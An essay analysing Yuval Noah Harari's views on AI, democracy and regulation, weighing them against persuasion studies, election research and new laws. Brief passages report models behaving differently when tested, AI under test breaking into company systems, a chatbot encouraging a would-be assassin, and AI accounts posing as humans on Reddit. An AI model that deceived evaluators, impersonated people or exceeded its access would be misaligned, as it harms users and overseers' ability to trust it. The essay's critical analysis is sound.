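Myanmar supports only half of the paperclip story. A machine did pursue a crude goal with terrible results, but it wasn't unstoppable, because Facebook's engineers could have changed the ranking at any time.

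### From attention to intimacy

In the 2023 essays and in *Nexus*, Harari argues that social media companies competed for attention and that AI companies will compete for intimacy. A feed can only show people what others have written, but a chatbot can talk to one person for months, learn what moves them and become a friend whose advice they trust. As a warning, he cites Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Chail had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot girlfriend, which replied that it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin.

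Harari sees democracy as a conversation, and he thinks bots threaten it. Citizens who argue may change each other's minds, but arguing with a bot is a waste of time because it has no mind to change and every reply helps it refine its message. If people can't tell which voices online are human, they may stop trusting any of them, so he wants governments to ban counterfeit humans, meaning AIs that pose as people. He told Noema that a democracy also needs citizens who see one another as rivals rather than enemies. Otherwise, he argues, every election becomes a war of survival and the losers have no reason to accept the result.

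### Why AI might favour tyranny

Harari (2018) had already argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for The Atlantic, that AI could give dictatorships an advantage over democracies. The Soviet Union sent its information to Moscow, where officials could not process it fast enough to make good decisions. The United States spread decisions among many people and grew richer. AI could turn the concentration of information from a dictatorship's main handicap into a strength, because machine learning tends to improve with more data. A government that put a billion people's medical records and DNA into one database would get better algorithms than a country that protected its patients' privacy.

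In the essay, Harari wrote that people should fear AI because it would "probably always obey its human masters", and he called it a tool and a weapon. By 2024 he had reversed this view and was insisting that AI is an agent, not a tool. A digital dictatorship, a state that uses data and algorithms to watch and steer its whole population, looks much more stable under the earlier view than under the later one.

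His best example of such surveillance also shows how badly it can work. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer in the occupied West Bank posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him. They let him go once they realised the mistake.

*Nexus* adds that a computer network runs day and night, whereas earlier secret police could not read most of what they collected. It also extends Harari's idea of shared fictions to machines. Money exists because people believe in it, but a social credit score, a running grade for a citizen's conduct, could exist because computers exchange it. Harari calls such a score an "inter-computer reality". If a bank's computer and a railway's both act on a woman's low score, she gets neither a loan nor a ticket, even if no person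 has formed an opinion of her.

China has no single national score for its citizens, although Philosophy Now's review of the book, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, treats such scoring as something China already does. Its social credit policy consists mostly of rules for companies and of blacklists, such as those for people who ignore court orders to pay their debts, though some cities have tried their own points schemes. Better evidence supports the plainer claim that AI helps autocrats. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

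Harari fears what he calls data colonialism, in which poorer countries supply data to the United States and China, and those two countries process it and keep most of the profit and control. He compares this to nineteenth-century empires, which took cotton from their colonies and sold them cloth. The comparison is imperfect, because copying data doesn't remove it from the country that produced it, and chips and engineers are at least as scarce as data. But a government whose hospitals and banks run on foreign software depends on the supplier.

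He also expects a "Silicon Curtain" to divide the world into digital spheres with different software, hardware and rules. The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans*, a March 2025 interview, quotes his warning that there might be a dozen digital empires, not two, and that competition among them would make armed conflict more likely. American limits on selling advanced chips to China fit this prediction, though Chinese companies have released powerful models that anyone in the West can download.

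### The dictator's dilemma

Harari also warns that AI threatens dictators. In *Noema* he observed that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but subordinates murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In *Nexus* he gives the example of Tiberius, who retired to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. Whoever has that control over an all-powerful ruler controls the state. In a democracy, a manipulator would also have to deal with the courts, the legislature and the press.

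Harari imagines an AI security system waking a future dictator at four in the morning to report that the defence minister is planning a coup and ask for permission to kill him. If the dictator believes the report, he lets the system control him, but if he ignores it, he may be killed within hours. Censorship is a smaller problem for dictators. A regime can frighten journalists into censoring themselves, but the threat of a labour camp doesn't work on a chatbot.

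The coup scenario is most plausible if the AI has aims of its own, and there is little evidence that it would. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace described a more ordinary way AI could harm an autocrat, which doesn't require it to have such aims. Frightened citizens and officials hide what they think, so the autocrat's algorithms learn from bad data and then confirm what he already believes. This fits Harari's reply to those who think AI will make central planning work. He argues that an AI at the centre will still make mistakes, and that a dictatorship has nobody to correct them.

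### Fakes in the 2024 elections

In The Economist in 2023, Harari asked readers to imagine what mass-produced political content might do to the 2024 American election. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. But researchers who looked for a larger effect did not find one. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in that year's UK general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. They saw no sign that these had changed a result.

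Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). In half of them, nobody meant to deceive anyone; some politicians, for example, used AI to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Lies were already plentiful, and they are limited by how many people want to believe them. These studies could miss small or private effects, but they are strong evidence against the idea that a flood of fakes would decide elections by itself.

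### What the persuasion experiments found

Harari was more worried about conversation than about fake pictures, and two large experiments published in December 2025 tested whether conversations with AI change people's opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for set positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat averaging nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such chat. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message from the same model. In a follow-up with a different model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

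The other team, Lin and colleagues, studied real elections. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

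A move of 3.9 points on a scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the 2,306 American participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so nobody was dealing with a counterfeit human. They had also agreed to talk to it, and David Rand, a senior author on both studies, told Waldron that it is hard to get voters to do that.

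The results support Harari's conclusion that machines can change political opinions, but not his account of how. In 2018 he predicted bots that would know our deepest fears and "press our emotional buttons better than our mother does". Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participants' own views and personal details, which increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked far better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These studies tested nine-minute chats, so we can learn little from them about intimacy built over months.

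The findings do support Harari's worry about truth. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when the researchers told it to pack in information, and 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would move people who disagreed with it by 26 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making a model persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

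The same ability can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave, while a control group chatted about something else. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop persisted two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's sampled claims true. Science later issued an expression of concern because, as Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. Their September 2026 correction, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, still reports a drop of about 20%.

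This is a problem for the argument in *Nexus*. Harari says truth loses because it takes a lot of work to find and explain, but a chatbot can write a patient, specific rebuttal with almost no effort. More information did bring these believers closer to the truth. He would presumably reply that somebody had instructed the chatbot to debunk their beliefs, and that a company or a political party could instruct it to do the opposite.

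## What does he want done, and what has come of it?

Harari wants people to know when they are talking to a chatbot, no matter who gives it instructions. He also wants governments to have AI tested before release, hold companies responsible for what their algorithms promote, and stop AIs from becoming legal persons. Several governments have passed weaker versions of these measures, some before he proposed them.

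### Counterfeit humans

In July 2023 Harari told the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva that it had become possible "to create billions of fake people", as Fortune reported. He proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for developers whose bots pass as human. He compares this to counterfeiting money, which states punish harshly because a currency stops working once people can't tell real notes from fake ones. Nobody needed a law against faking people before, because nobody could do it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made the same comparison in The Atlantic that May, and Harari credits him in *Nexus*. The ban would cover only bots that pretend to be human, so an AI doctor could still advise patients if it told them it was an AI. Harari answers the objection that this restricts free speech by saying that free speech is a human right, which bots don't have.

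Since July 2019 California has forbidden people to use a bot that hides its nature in order to sell something or influence a vote. A second California law, on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. The EU's AI Act is broader, because it covers any system meant to interact with people, whatever the purpose. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if they don't. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act, including its main rules for high-risk systems.

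Enforcing such laws is much harder than writing them. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. The forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them. California's bot law would not have applied, since the accounts were neither selling anything nor campaigning. Anyone can also download a capable model and run it privately, and a foreign intelligence service will not label its bots to comply with EU law.

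The comparison with money suggests a remedy that would threaten anonymity. A banknote is hard to forge because the state prints security features on it. People have no such features, so somebody would have to check identities to prove that an account belongs to a human. This would expose dissidents and anyone else with a good reason to stay anonymous. Some researchers have proposed digital credentials that show someone is a person without revealing which person, but somebody would still have to issue them. Harari's defenders can answer that money still works despite forgers. A law only has to keep fakes rare, and a few large platforms carry most of the conversation. I find this convincing for commercial chatbots but much less so for covert political operations.

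Disclosure also does less than Harari might hope. It helps people know whom they are talking to, but it doesn't protect their opinions. Participants in the American election experiment knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their opinions.

### Who answers for a recommendation?

Harari thinks a user who posts a lie is exercising free speech, but a company whose software picks that post and shows it to millions has made an editorial decision and should be liable for it, as an editor would be. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what their users post, and several courts have extended that protection to recommendations. But in August 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. On that ground, it let a mother sue the company for recommending videos of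 a "blackout challenge" that her ten-year-old daughter had died attempting.

The rule would have given Facebook a financial reason to change its ranking in Myanmar. It could also make companies too cautious. Every feed has to put something at the top, and a company that fears lawsuits may demote reports of a massacre along with posts calling for one.

### Testing AI like a medicine

In his 2023 Economist essay, which Econlib quotes, Harari argued that technology companies should not release AI tools before making them safe, just as drug companies must first test for short-term and long-term side effects. He wanted an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for AI. The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI* reports that in Geneva he asked for slower deployment, not slower development. It quotes him as saying that a sophisticated AI in a laboratory was like a dangerous virus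 in a laboratory, and that there was "a margin of safety there". The example was poor, because viruses do escape from laboratories, and in 2026 AI models under test broke into real companies' systems.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which Science published in May 2024, presents a more careful version of the idea. Harari and Kahneman were among its 25 authors, most of whom were computer scientists. The paper points out that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model may do something in a slightly different setting that it didn't do in the test, or even behave differently because someone is testing it. The paper therefore proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer. Before taking a risky step, the developer would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with claims that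 others can check, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Outside auditors would have access to the model from the start of development.

Nobody can be sure how fast AI will advance, so the authors proposed rules that tighten automatically when a system reaches a specified capability and relax if progress slows. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict what those systems may do on their own, or halt the work. They also asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Stuart Russell, a co-author, said in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies.

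Neither Europe nor California has gone that far. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Under both laws, a company can release a model without a regulator's approval. China comes closer to Harari's proposal. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. But the same rules require the output to uphold "core socialist values", so the testing partly serves to enforce censorship.

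Pierre Lemieux had this kind of outcome in mind in his Econlib reply to Harari's essay. He called it a "tragic illusion" that the state would protect people from the robots, because its strongmen might instead unleash them on disobedient individuals. He thought the danger would be much lower if AI stayed free and was shared among individuals, companies and decentralised governments. Harari needs to answer this objection because he also fears digital dictatorship.

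He gives part of one in *Nexus*, in four principles for democracies that use computers to watch people:

- **Benevolence.** Whoever collects information about a person must use it to help that person, as a family doctor does, and not to manipulate them.
- **Decentralisation.** Neither the state nor a company should hold all the data in one place. A health service that can't see police files is less efficient, and Harari regards that as a safeguard.
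- **Mutuality.** If governments and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens must be able to watch them more closely too.
- **Room for change and rest.** A system must not fix people for ever in the category it predicted for them, or keep scoring and correcting them without a break.

The second and third principles rule out the kind of control that Lemieux fears. A regulator can also test products without owning them, just as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs without making them. Lemieux's alternative is less decentralised than it sounds, because a handful of companies build the strongest models. But someone has to enforce the principles. A government that can refuse a licence can ask for favours in return for one, and a president could use the power to halt an AI project to punish its owner. So I think Lemieux's objection is strong against licensing and halting powers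 unless independent courts can review each decision, and weak against a rule that bots must identify themselves.

### AI immigrants and legal persons

At Davos in January 2026 Harari asked leaders to think of AIs as immigrants who travel at the speed of light and need no visas. They would bring benefits, such as AI doctors, teachers and border guards to stop human immigrants. Opponents of immigration say newcomers take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal. In Digital Watch's transcript, Harari doubts this is true of all human immigrants but is sure it will be true of AIs, most of which would answer to a company or government in China or the United States. "Import" would be more accurate, since AIs are bought and sold. But governments worry about loyalty with imports too. Britain, for example, ordered its phone companies to remove the Chinese firm Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks.

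He then asked whether countries would recognise these AIs as legal persons. A legal person is anything, human or not, to which the law gives rights and duties, such as the right to own property or to sue. Corporations are legal persons in many countries, as are some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Harari argues that this has been a harmless fiction because humans always made the decisions. A trustee decides whether a god sues, and executives decide whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, buys another firm. An AI, however, could manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a corporation without a human making the decisions.

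One country's decision could also force others to respond. If the United States recognised millions of AIs as persons and they founded companies, other governments would have to admit those companies or shut them out. If AIs founded a religion, governments would have to decide whether freedom of religion covered its AI priests. Harari added that bots had already operated as persons on social media for a decade, though no one had decided that they should.

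American states have so far moved the other way. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny personhood to AI. The same laws deny it to animals and features of the environment, so a river could not be a legal person there as it can in New Zealand. The newsletter Future of Citizenship agrees with Harari that AI is a bad fit for legal personality, but notes that the worldwide ban he calls for would be hard to achieve.

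Such bans also don't cover much of what he describes, because an AI could run a company without being a legal person itself. Delaware, where many large American firms are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human beings, but a director who signs whatever the software recommends would satisfy that rule. A more useful law would make a named person answer for what the company does, whether or not that person understood the decision.

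There is also a case for personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, partly because it would let manufacturers escape responsibility. I think they were right, because the people who profited from an AI can compensate those it harms, which an AI with no money of its own can't do. Opposing personhood is also the best reply to Bender's worry that talk of AI agents lets companies avoid responsibility, since Harari calls AI an agent but still opposes making it legally responsible.

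### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023 Harari signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), as Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* reported. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm. They said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. But training is part of development, and Harari said in Geneva four months later that he did not want to slow development.

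More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, but the big laboratories carried on. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. In July Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company. The Decoder later judged that the letter had not affected the industry's pace.

The institute tried again on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Harari signed it. In a comment published in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), he called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and said that controllable tools could deliver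 AI's benefits more safely. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

The statement is stricter than the 2023 letter because it has no end date, but it is also vaguer. It doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, how anyone would measure consensus, or which training runs would count as attempts at superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported it, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that any reasonable version would have little effect on AI development in the next few years. That limited effect makes the statement easier for people to sign and for companies to ignore.

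In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's page lists hundreds of signatories, including Harris and Raskin, Harari's co-authors on the New York Times essay, but Harari is not listed there either.

This fits what he said in Geneva that July, when, Fortune reported, he named the collapse of trust as the most imminent threat and said that dictatorships might manage without trust but democracies could not. He has also warned of extinction. In September 2023, again according to Fortune, he said that humanity might not survive, and that even if it did, hundreds of millions of lives could be destroyed. The paper in Science also warns of human extinction. He seems to see the loss of trust as the nearest threat and extinction as the most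 severe, and these views are consistent.

Harari most recently said what he wants on 5 October 2026, in a conversation in London with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (The Nerve, 2026) is an edited version of that conversation. When Ressa asked whether AI development should stop or pause, he replied that this was "obviously not what we advocate" and pointed to the benefits for medicine, transport and schools. He said people should use the AI that exists and not race to superintelligence, which he called "ideological, almost religious". The AI that existed in October 2026 was far more powerful than GPT-4, the limit proposed in the 2023 letter, so "existing AI" is a limit that changes every few months unless somebody fixes it in law.

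He also told Ressa that there is no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. Geoffrey Hinton, his co-author on the Science paper, offers the counterexample of a baby controlling its mother. Hinton's explanation is a better argument for caution than the chicken comparison, because he says evolution gave mothers the instincts that make this possible and engineers don't yet know how to build anything similar into AI.

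### Trust and inevitability

Harari often describes asking the leaders of AI companies why they are moving so fast when they admit the risks. They say they can't trust their human competitors to slow down. When he asks whether they will be able to trust the superintelligent AI they are building, they say yes. He finds this absurd, because people have thousands of years of experience with other people and none with superintelligence. At Davos he told a story, which he called part myth and part history, about Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his northern enemies. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over.

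The developers' position is less contradictory than he makes it sound. A company can race without fully trusting its own AI if it believes a rival's would be worse, and every rival can reason the same way. The companies have no way to check that the others have stopped. Harari wants humans to build trust with one another first, but the practical part of that is inspection, such as the supercomputer monitoring he and his co-authors proposed in Science.

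In an August 2026 interview with The Economist, Harari argued that trust is already moving from people to algorithms. In InoSMI's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a Russian translation, he cites people who distrust bankers but trust the code behind cryptocurrencies, and people who distrust editors but get their news from a feed arranged by an algorithm. He also called it irresponsible to claim that an AI takeover is inevitable. He mocked Musk for talking as if he could do nothing about it, though Musk is the richest man in the world and heads a huge AI company. Harari noted that Musk expected AI to take over within ten years, yet worried about a civil war over immigration in Britain in twenty.

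The attack on Musk is fair, but the same criticism applies to Harari. At Davos he said, without qualification, that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". He was more careful in the interview, where he said that AI would take over in ten years if people carried on as they were, but that in 2026 they were still in control.
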